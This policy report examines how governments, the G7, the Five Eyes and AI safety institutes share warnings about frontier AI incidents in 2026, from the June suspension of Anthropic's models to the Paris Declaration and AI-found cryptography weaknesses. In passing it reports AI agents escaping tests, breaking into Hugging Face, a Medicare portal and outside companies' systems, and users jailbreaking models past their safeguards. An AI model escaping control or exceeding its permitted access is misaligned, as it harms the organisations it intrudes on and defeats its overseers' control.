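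National cybersecurity agencies, which have their own G7 group, produced something more practical that month: a list of the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, an inventory of the parts that make up a system. Germany and Italy negotiated the list (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). A hospital that hears of a fault in one component can check such an inventory to see whether it uses that component, which it might otherwise not know. In June the group issued a declaration on cyber threats that listed AI-enabled attacks and the manipulation of models among its concerns, as Digital Watch's *European Commission welcomes the new G7 cybersecurity declaration* reported.

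### The June order and the "trusted partners"

A government can do little to check a warning about a model it is not allowed to use. In June 2026, G7 members learned how quickly they could lose access. Anthropic had released its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, early that month. Mythos is particularly good at finding software flaws, a skill useful for both fixing and exploiting them.

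Amazon and other companies warned the US government that users could jailbreak Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, tricking them into ignoring their safeguards, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone on 12 June. The company disputed the danger, saying it had found only a few relatively minor vulnerabilities, none of which could defeat the safeguards alone, according to *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*.

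The order was a response to a warning about AI that companies had given to one government. It is not publicly known whether Washington showed its allies the evidence before cutting off their citizens.

The G7 leaders' summit opened three days later at Evian, in France. At the opening dinner, several delegations discussed a way around the restrictions, mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Diplomats told Reuters that under the plan "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, would regain access (*G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, The Jerusalem Post). The delegations had a practical reason to ask, because before the order organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to search their own systems for weaknesses, including some that supplied health care, power or water.

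On 17 June the leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and issued a joint statement. They promised closer coordination on advanced AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The trusted partners scheme was still under discussion when they left.

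The phrase appeared again on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). The partners were around 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and deal with security risks. By then the government had also told OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners.

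The restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days and ended without an agreed right of access for the allies. Access was still on the Five Eyes security ministers' agenda in late August. An institute without access to a model can neither find early warning signs itself nor check those that Washington sends. Britain's AI Security Institute could report the unauthorised actions of Mythos 5 in August because it had the model to test.

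### The October meetings

Finance ministers took the first operational decision in mid-October, when they approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI during the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok. The Indian Express reported that finance ministries and central banks will simulate AI-driven cyberattacks to test their existing procedures, then revise their manuals. Private banks may join some of the simulations.

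The finance track had some practice at this, because its Cyber Expert Group, which brings together specialists from finance ministries, central banks and regulators, ran a cross-border exercise on a large cyberattack in 2024. The group has also encouraged governments to monitor AI and work with companies and academics on the new risks to cybersecurity (HM Treasury, 2025). Finance is probably the easiest place for the G7 to start, because regulators already require banks to report serious cyberattacks and talk to their foreign counterparts when a bank is in trouble. An exercise could show where these arrangements fall short. For instance, a central bank might learn that an escaped AI agent was behind an attack but have no contact at the developer that could shut the agent down.

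The digital ministers met online on 20 October. Jiji Press reported that they discussed how to share information and ensure rapid reporting when a cyberattack involves advanced AI, and that they agreed to consider common methods of assessing risk. France published the outcome as a chair's statement, which is the presidency's account of the discussion and commits the other members less than a joint declaration would.

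春夏冬 gives the fullest account, based on the Japanese government's provisional translation of the ministers' statement. The ministers discussed unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, a subject they had left out in May. According to the statement, members need a coordinated and convergent approach to identifying and understanding the risks and incidents of frontier models and to sharing information about them. The ministers set no deadline and did not define an incident.

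They also considered a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's tracks, including when a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI affects several fields at once. Four groups currently divide this work: the digital ministers' working group, the cybersecurity agencies' group, the finance track's Cyber Expert Group and the foreign affairs track's Ise-Shima Cyber Group.

If AI agents attacked banks in Frankfurt and Milan through a flaw in widely used software, Germany's cybersecurity agency would hear about the flaw, its central bank about the failed payments, and its foreign ministry about any sign that a state was responsible. Each could tell its counterparts in its own G7 group, but no group would have all the information. A high-level group could combine it if its members could reach one another within hours. The ministers treated such a group as one option among several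 and did not decide to create it.

The statement attributes to the French presidency alone the view that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are inherently global. Chairs often write this way when they cannot get every member to agree, so the wording may reflect a disagreement. Three weeks later, the signatories of the Paris Declaration adopted almost the same sentence as their own, and the United States was not on the published lists of signatories.

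The ministers also kept the AI discussion small. The OECD was the only outside participant on AI security. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the meeting only for its other subject, protecting young people online. The chair's statement stresses the G7's role as a place for like-minded states to coordinate, a description that leaves out China.

### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to

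On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 government leaders, company executives and researchers, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. The meeting continued the conversation from the Evian lunch, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The resulting Paris Declaration, also called the Paris Call, is not a G7 text, since states outside the group signed it and several members did not.

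The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) contains three commitments. Under the first, governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them that rival states could also consult.

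In the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use matters because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal were both internal systems.

The third commitment deals with warnings, and its wording weakens as it goes on. The signatories first pledge "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They describe rapid alert systems as essential and want to build them on existing arrangements for responding to incidents. However, they only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. ABC Color, following the Élysée's communiqué, reported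 that the signatories would study creating such a mechanism, although they had left open whether one was needed.

Classification may be the most useful of these steps. Governments disagreed in 2026 about what counted as serious. The break-in at Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold, while a European Commission official thought the AI Act could apply to a model that escapes from a test. If France warned Canada of a "serious" incident today, Canadian officials would not know what France meant. With a common scale, governments could also agree in advance that an event at the top of it requires a phone call the same day.

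The information to be shared under the declaration concerns "serious cyber and AI control incidents and other material precursor signals of serious harm". The signatories did not define these terms. An AI control incident presumably means a loss of control, so the Hugging Face break-in would count as both a cyber and an AI control incident. The reference to precursor signals is broader than the Californian law and could cover results such as those from Anthropic's simulation of one of its own break-ins. But whether a result is "material" is largely for whoever holds it to judge, and that will usually be the developer.

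This wording covers biological misuse poorly, although under the first commitment evaluators should pay particular attention to misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that caught a customer using its model to design a pathogen could report this only as a precursor signal, because it would be neither a cyber incident nor a control incident.

The signatories did not define "timely", whereas the EU's code of practice sets deadlines in days. They named no office to receive reports and set no rules on what a recipient may do with them. They envisaged reports from companies to governments, between governments and between companies. They did not limit exchanges between governments to allies or other signatories, so a state could warn China without departing from the text.

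Governments also promised secure and confidential channels for employees who want to report systemic risks. These could matter more than the language on incidents, because employees could tell officials about risks that their company chose not to report.

### Who signed

The governments involved published different lists. The table compares the Dutch list with the one in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

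| | Canadian list, evening of 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | Ten: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Sakana AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

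The Canadian government said that the declaration was open to new endorsements and that it was updating the statement, so three more states may have joined overnight. But the nine states on the Dutch list are exactly those whose leaders took part in the meeting, so Dutch officials may have listed participants as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November. Global News named Japan among the first to endorse the text. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes what the prime minister told the meeting and does not mention a signature. Six signatures are therefore certain and Japan's is likely, but Britain's and Sierra Leone's are in doubt.

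Even on the longer list, only four of the seven G7 countries signed. Germany, Italy, the United States and the European Union are on neither list. The texts also differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian version, which may be an earlier draft, omits the word.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, so the American government knew what was being offered. Three large American companies, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed without the government. Google and Meta did not sign, although models from both had entered outside companies' systems during tests. The three that signed can now cite a public promise when they warn a foreign government directly. But Washington could limit what they share. Its June order cut off foreign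 users of an American model within days of the model's release, and it could restrict technical information in the same way.

China did not sign, and neither list includes a Chinese company. However, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI was among the 16 companies that made the earlier Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Paris signatories cite those commitments as groundwork. They also cite a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". This is probably the appeal for stronger human oversight that leaders from more than twenty countries made on 21 September, and which France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. So many texts overlap that an official would struggle to work out which governments and companies had promised to warn which others.

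### Whether voluntary promises are enough

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the declaration's contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He pointed to the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed several people. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier over violent content but had not told the police. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, also thinks the declaration lacks means of enforcement, Stanciuc reported. The Élysée's communiqué has no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

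One reason to start with voluntary steps is that a binding agreement would have needed the consent of the American government, which did not sign even this voluntary one. Without that consent, three American companies would have promised nothing. Governments also learned most of what they know about the incidents of 2026 from companies that volunteered information. And legislators cannot write a good reporting duty until someone has defined what companies must report, which the work on classification might do.

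The Hiroshima process gives this argument modest support. A voluntary code led to a reporting framework in little more than a year, and participation then grew by more than half. But the growth was in companies describing their procedures, which is easy for them. Admitting a failure is harder. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about four weeks to tell the Australian agency about a break-in it already had on record, which suggests how a company may behave when it has the choice. A legal deadline probably would have shortened that delay, but a promise to be "timely" might not have.

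More time was lost because OpenAI's email went to an address for public tip-offs. Governments could prevent such delays without any new law by publishing a contact for AI incidents and keeping someone on duty to answer it. The Paris signatories did not agree to do so, though it would have been one of the easiest promises to make and check.

### What the G7 adds to the Five Eyes

The G7 adds governments with their own expertise. Japan has an AI safety institute, and France is home to Mistral AI, a developer that signed in Paris. Germany and Italy contribute experienced cybersecurity agencies. The European Union can legally require developers to provide information that the smaller Five Eyes members can only request. G7 meetings also include financial regulators and sometimes company executives. They would have to act on many warnings, but a secret Five Eyes report might take weeks to reach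 them.

G7 members have no shared system of releasability markings, no common network for secret reports and no presumption that they will share what they collect. Australia and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes but not to the G7. If Britain learned through the Five Eyes about a break-in at an Australian agency, originator control could prevent it from telling Italy. Under the same rule, American, British and Canadian officials might be unable to tell their French or Japanese colleagues about an incident they know of in a Chinese laboratory.

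The G7 is therefore better suited to sharing bare warnings and the technical causes of incidents than to sharing secret intelligence. The two groups could complement each other if Five Eyes agencies routinely wrote sanitised versions of their reports that their governments could pass to the other G7 members.

Extending a G7 channel to rivals would be much harder. Russia belonged to the group, then called the G8, until the other members suspended it in 2014 for annexing Crimea. The G7 foreign ministers began talks in Paris on the day of Macron's AI meeting. In the declaration that followed, the FCDO's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026), they condemned China for supplying Russia with weapons, military training and components and said they intended to take action. Britain may reach more countries in 2027, when it presides over the G20, which includes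 China and Russia. The G7 presidency passes to the United States at the same time, and Washington will decide whether the high-level group returns to the agenda.

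## Deciding which information can go to whom

An official who holds a report of an AI incident must decide how much, if anything, to tell each possible recipient. Releasability markings and originator control determine whose permission the official needs, but they don't show whether a warning would do more good than harm.

What an official can share depends largely on what the recipient could do with it. The name of a faulty program could help a health regulator in Italy protect hospitals, but it could also help a hostile intelligence agency break into hospitals that have not updated the program. The official must also consider the company that supplied the report, which may disclose less next time if its secrets spread.

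Politics can affect the decision too. In October 2024 about 40 researchers tested several AI systems at a US government exercise and found many ways around their safeguards. The government never published the results. People familiar with the matter said officials wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A written procedure cannot prevent this, but it can require officials to record their reasons.

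### The network of safety institutes

AI safety institutes often have to decide which information to share with whom, because they test models before release. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. New Zealand was the only Five Eyes country missing. Germany and Italy were represented through the EU, and China was not a member.

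The members agreed to share research findings, their own test results, ways of interpreting those results, and technical tools, all "as appropriate", which leaves each institute to decide what to share. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes.

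The new name fits the network's work, which has mostly been comparing test methods. In its first joint exercise, in late 2024, institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, and compared their results. In 2025 they tested how models behave in different languages, and then whether AI agents leak sensitive data or help with fraud and cyberattacks. Using a public model makes cooperation easier because no company has to reveal a secret. No public record shows members using the network to exchange test results for an unreleased model or to warn one another of an incident.

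### Three tiers of information

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (Thurnherr, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for what the network should exchange. It focuses on the British and American institutes because both countries have frontier developers, which gives their institutes more information to share and makes sharing it riskier.

Under the proposal, an official first asks whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, increase other institutes' capacity or help them reach a consensus. If it would, the official then asks whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance research into more capable AI or endanger national security. If the answer to both questions is no, the institute shares the information by default. If either answer is yes, the institute withholds it from the network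 for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. It decides unclear cases one by one, according to domestic priorities.

Thurnherr calls the first tier "No Brainers". It includes lessons about running an institute, standards for testing models and managing risk, and testing software such as Britain's Inspect. It also includes definitions of an AI incident, such as how much damage an event must cause to count as one.

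The "Gray Area" contains early research results, forecasts of what future models will be able to do, detailed test methods, and test results for models already on the market. The risk of sharing this information depends partly on how detailed it is. A summary that says a model is good at finding software flaws might be harmless, while the full results could damage the institute's relationship with the developer.

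"High Trust" information includes pre-release test results, access to unreleased models, and trade secrets such as model weights. Thurnherr also puts detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier AI companies in this category, because a thief could learn from them how to steal a model, but suggests that less detailed versions could go to the network.

The main risk behind these tiers is a leak, which becomes more likely with each additional recipient. A rival state that obtained a model's weights could catch up with the leading developers, and a criminal group could run the model without any safety rules. Safety knowledge can also improve capability. To find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, testers have to learn how to get that help from it, and their instructions would help anyone who wanted the weapon. Leaked results can show competitors which lines of research are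 promising. Even research aimed only at safety tends to make models more reliable, and so more useful.

The institutes also depend on the goodwill of companies that may have no legal duty to tell them anything. If an institute shares a company's information too widely, the company can stop cooperating.

This caution puts those without access at a disadvantage. Britain's institute could test Anthropic's Mythos model, but the European Commission could not. In April 2026 Germany's cybersecurity agency could rely only on its conversations with the company, according to Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil în Europa*, which summarises reporting by Politico. A spokesman for the Dutch cybersecurity agency said the real impact of the flaws Mythos had found was hard to verify without technical details.

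The proposal works better for routine research than for incidents. It counts consensus, trust and capacity as benefits but gives little weight to the harm that a prompt warning could prevent. An official who followed it strictly might hold back a report of a break-in while the agent responsible was entering a partner's network. The proposal also sorts whole categories of information, although Thurnherr acknowledges that later work should divide them more finely.

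### How governments decide about software flaws

Governments have long made a similar decision about software flaws. When an intelligence agency finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker, who will repair it, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy. The United States decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. "Equities" are the competing interests of the agencies involved. The review board for this process includes intelligence agencies and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury.

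The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations, and also considers the effect on relations with other countries. Its options between full disclosure and silence include publishing advice on protection without describing the flaw and informing allied governments privately. GCHQ published a similar British procedure in 2018, which starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest.

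In 2022 the NSA disclosed dozens of previously unknown flaws to software makers, according to HS Today's *NSA Publishes 2022 Cybersecurity Year in Review*, but it gave no figure for those it kept secret. Keeping a flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's attack tool and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it, and in May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

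This process suits AI findings badly because it depends on the maker being able to repair a flaw once told of it, and a weakness in an AI model may have no patch. If a certain kind of request gets a model to ignore its safeguards, the developer cannot fix the problem by correcting a line of code, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers set together during training. More training may make the trick work less often without eliminating it. Telling the developer still helps, but publishing the trick could help attackers for as long as people use the model.

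Deciding whom to tell is harder still for models with public weights. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer cannot recall them or force anyone to install a safer version. Disclosure then mainly benefits those who might be attacked with the model, such as a bank that can prepare for a new kind of attack. The same weakness may also affect several competitors' models, so the government must decide how many companies to tell, possibly including a Chinese one.

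Some AI incidents fall outside the process. The American charter excludes misconfigured systems, and an unintended internet connection, like the one behind Anthropic's break-ins, is a misconfiguration. The charter also allows agreements with private partners that restrict what the government may disclose, which is a large gap because companies make most of the discoveries in this field.

Secrecy may also protect less than it used to. A government that keeps a flaw secret is relying on nobody else finding it soon, which becomes less likely as more developers run models that search for flaws continuously. The American process requires an annual review of which flaws to keep secret, but that is probably too infrequent for AI findings.

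### One report, seven fields

Officials can often divide a report into parts and decide separately who can receive each one. For example, an American developer might tell its government about an AI agent that escaped from a test. The agent got out through a flaw in testing software that many companies use, then spent two days inside a freight company's network. The table below is the author's illustration and does not describe any government's practice.

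| Field | A Five Eyes partner could | A G7 partner could | A rival could | The public could | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That it happened | Look for similar cases in its laboratories and networks | Do the same, and alert its regulators | Check its own developers' tests | Ask companies whether they are affected | Everyone, at once |
| Time and affected systems | Compare them with network records and intercepted traffic | Compare them with its companies' records | Find traces in its own networks, or pick out a weak target | Protect their data, if they are customers; criminals could join the attack | Allies at once; a rival if the agent may have reached its networks; the public once the freight company is secure |
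| Model identity | Have its safety institute test the model | Restrict the model's use and question the developer | Restrict the model too, or try to steal it | Choose whether to keep using it | Allies at once; everyone if the model is on sale or its weights are public |
| Cause | Inspect its own test environments | Do the same | Do the same | Help find similar faults, if they are researchers | Everyone, in general terms; the software's maker in full |
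| Method, step by step | Write software that detects the attack, or copy it | Do the same | Do the same | Do the same; criminals would mostly copy it | The software's maker and the allied technical staff who need it |
| Safeguards that failed | Test whether its own safeguards share the fault | Do the same | Fix its own safeguards, or learn to evade American ones | Press for better ones | Allied safety institutes in detail; others in a sentence |
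| Remedy | Apply it | Apply it | Apply it, or work out the flaw from it | Apply it | Everyone, on the day the repair comes out |

The Five Eyes and G7 columns are almost identical. The report came from a company and reveals no intelligence source, so Italy could use it just as well as Australia could, if there were a secure way to send the technical details to Rome. The two columns would differ much more if the NSA had learned of the incident by intercepting a foreign developer's messages.

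A rival would receive roughly what the public receives, sometimes earlier. The main exception is when the agent has entered the rival's networks. If the freight company were Chinese, officials in Beijing might take the break-in for an American attack. They would need to know when it happened and which systems it affected, and they would need some evidence that the agent had acted without orders. These details could also help them secure the network, and sharing them would do the United States little harm.

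Attackers routinely compare a program before and after an update to find out what the update repaired, so a government that gives a rival the remedy early may also reveal the method of attack. Releasing the repair to everyone on the same day is safer. A combination of fields in an incident report can also reveal more than any single field. For example, the date of the incident and the type of safeguard that failed might be enough for a competitor to identify an unreleased model.

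### The cryptography findings of 2026

Much of the internet's security depends on cryptography, which scrambles messages and proves who sent them by using mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. In 2026 AI models began to find faster ways to solve some of these problems. Such a discovery harms nobody by itself, but it is a clear precursor signal. The OECD's incident monitor classed the first findings as a hazard in *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026).

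Anthropic published those findings on 28 July. The most important was an attack on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents. Claude Mythos Preview developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours. It cut the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer, but the larger versions are still impractical to break. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic also announced the result the same day on a public forum run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. Disclosure was easy in this case because, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains, the findings did not affect any system in use.

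The next findings concerned lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's new post-quantum cryptography standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattice problems. Post-quantum cryptography should withstand quantum computers, future machines that could break much of today's encryption. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers based on the work of an unreleased Claude model. One described a quantum attack on some of these problems that is faster than earlier methods only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. The attack would need a machine with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, more than could be built from all the atoms in the observable universe, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The other three papers increased the company's confidence in a simpler type of lattice.

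This time Anthropic sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing its papers. The cryptographers heard on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. A panel of 21 of them, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, used the time to prepare an independent assessment, which came out on the same day as the papers. The panel found that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard.

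The secret did not last those two weeks. *Nature* ran a speculative story on 26 November, and three days later an Anthropic researcher posted a link to the panel's new website, which promised a statement on a significant incident. Rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption behind banking or cryptocurrencies. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, puts more of the blame on commentators who would not wait. One early sentence saying that no system in use was at risk would probably have prevented most of the alarm and revealed very little.

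### The findings that remain secret

On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported an American official as saying that this was separate from the lattice papers. The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

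Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had "promptly" told the US government and had consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how quickly they told the government.

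The US government is therefore the first known recipient. It is less clear when its allies heard. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and "valid" and said it related to algorithms in current use, but he gave no specifics (CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*). He may have seen the details, since his centre is part of GCHQ, or he may have relied on the NSA's judgement.

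German officials seemed less certain. Arab News' *Germany’s cybersecurity agency urges AI-proof encryption upgrades* reports that the country's cybersecurity agency also saw no immediate, widespread threat, but stressed that this was "based on available information", and that its president, Claudia Plattner, said the actual risk was difficult to determine. A European Commission spokesman said Europe shared the American assessment, according to Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). Yet European officials had to judge the risk and calm the public without reliable information, according to a Politico report summarised in Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*. This suggests that Britain knew more than the EU, as one would expect from the structure of the Five Eyes, but public remarks are weak evidence of what officials have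 read.

Some companies may also have known more than allied governments did. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, moved its own deadline for switching to post-quantum cryptography from 2029 to 2027 "based on new information", its chief executive said in WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. He did not say whether that information was confidential. Nothing public indicates that the US told China anything beyond the announcement, which reached China and Italy at the same time.

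Of the seven fields, the governments and companies published the remedy and kept the method secret. This worked because the remedy already existed. Organisations can adopt the post-quantum standards without knowing what is wrong with the older systems, and advice to adopt them reveals much less than a software update would.

Admitting that the discovery existed was riskier here than in the freight company example, because mathematicians who know that a problem has a weakness can search for it with more confidence. The companies' assurance about the new standards also narrowed the search to older systems. The governments could hardly have avoided the admission, since organisations would not have hurried without a reason.

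The hardest choice is whether to tell allies which algorithms are affected. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days before they publish a flaw, but replacing cryptography takes years. Britain wants to replace it in its highest-priority systems by 2031 and in the rest by 2035. Publishing the method now would expose everyone who had not finished. But a German official who doesn't know which systems are weakest cannot decide which to replace first. Washington could give allied agencies the list of affected algorithms and keep the method secret, though no public source shows whether it has done so. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expects Europe to get the crucial information late and called that very problematic.

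Secrecy also works only for a limited time because, as OpenAI and Anthropic point out, American laboratories are not the only ones doing this cryptography research. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the danger that thieves could also steal the findings from the companies. According to the NSA, adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, and no upgrade can protect what they have copied. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the agency had asked both companies to suspend their research. The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP's questions. The companies argued publicly that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

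The NSA has competing interests because it both protects American secrets and reads foreign ones. A weakness in widely used encryption could help it read foreign secrets until other countries switch to other encryption. Nobody has said publicly whether the findings went through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or whether that process, which was designed for software flaws, would cover a mathematical discovery.

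## Crisis lines and military notifications between rivals

Governments sometimes warn their rivals, even though they keep much from their allies. For much of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union warned each other about the weapons they aimed at each other, and the United States and Russia still do. They began with confidence-building measures, limited steps that lower the risk of one rival misreading another. A government might announce a missile test in advance, invite foreign officers to watch an exercise, or agree on rules for warships that meet at sea.

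*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) explains why these measures suit states that distrust each other. Many are voluntary, so a government stakes less of its credibility on them than on a treaty. They can also start small, and governments can easily change or abandon them. The paper came out of a workshop co-hosted by OpenAI, where participants listed crisis hotlines and incident sharing among their measures for AI. Rival states have used hotlines for more than sixty years.

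### The Moscow–Washington line

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took many hours to arrive, according to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020). Thomas Schelling, who studied the strategy of conflict, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, had suggested a direct link in 1958. Simon and Simon's *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017) recounts that the two governments were already negotiating one in 1962, but the talks stalled until the crisis showed why they needed it. They signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

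The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), in the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) copy, says only that the line is for use "in time of emergency". FAS's *Hotline* reports that the American government had suggested, as an example, a military crisis that directly threatened either country and moved too fast for normal consultation.

The heads of government send the messages, each in their own language. The line carried text because a telephone would have encouraged hasty replies and mistranslations. Both ends authenticated messages with encoding machines, which combined the text with random characters from key tapes. Each government made the tapes for reading its own messages and delivered them to the other through the embassies. A message that decoded into sensible Russian had therefore almost certainly come from the Soviet terminal.

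Neither side has published a full list of the times it used the line. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes during the Cold War. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020) dates the first use to Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. But the U.S. State Department's *217. Editorial Note*, part of the official American history, treats a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on 5 June 1967 as the first substantive one. Israel had just gone to war with Egypt and Syria, which Moscow supported. Over the next six days the line carried 20 messages.

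President Lyndon Johnson sent the message most relevant to AI incidents on 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. He told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Without that explanation, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war. Johnson wanted the Soviets to believe him, and they could check his account against the movements they saw.

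Other messages were less reassuring. On 10 June Kosygin threatened military action unless Israel stopped within hours, and Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. President Richard Nixon used the line to pressure Moscow in 1971, and Jimmy Carter said he had used it for the harshest message of his presidency, about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Neither side had used the line in the three weeks before the 1967 war, when it might have helped most.

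Simon and Simon add that the line outpaced ordinary diplomacy, which deprived leaders of information still moving through slower channels. This could be a serious problem in AI incidents, since the first explanation may be wrong, as Anthropic's was in July 2026.

### Nuclear accidents and incidents at sea

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents on 30 September 1971. It requires each to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The side whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless. Each must also notify the other if its missile warning system detects unidentified objects or shows signs of interference, if that could create the same risk. Other arrangements cover power station accidents.

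According to FAS's summary, the agreement directs governments to send these notices over the leaders' line when a situation needs prompt clarification. The line's encoding therefore also authenticates accident notices sent over it. Neither government has published how many notices it has sent, and there may have been very few.

The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents is the closest Cold War precedent for a duty to report AI incidents to a rival. It obliges a state to admit its own failure before it knows the cause. Both states accepted this because the rival might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. A similar misunderstanding could arise if an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during an American test. The agreement offers less support for a duty to report near misses, such as an agent misbehaving inside an American laboratory, because a rival could not mistake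 them for attacks.

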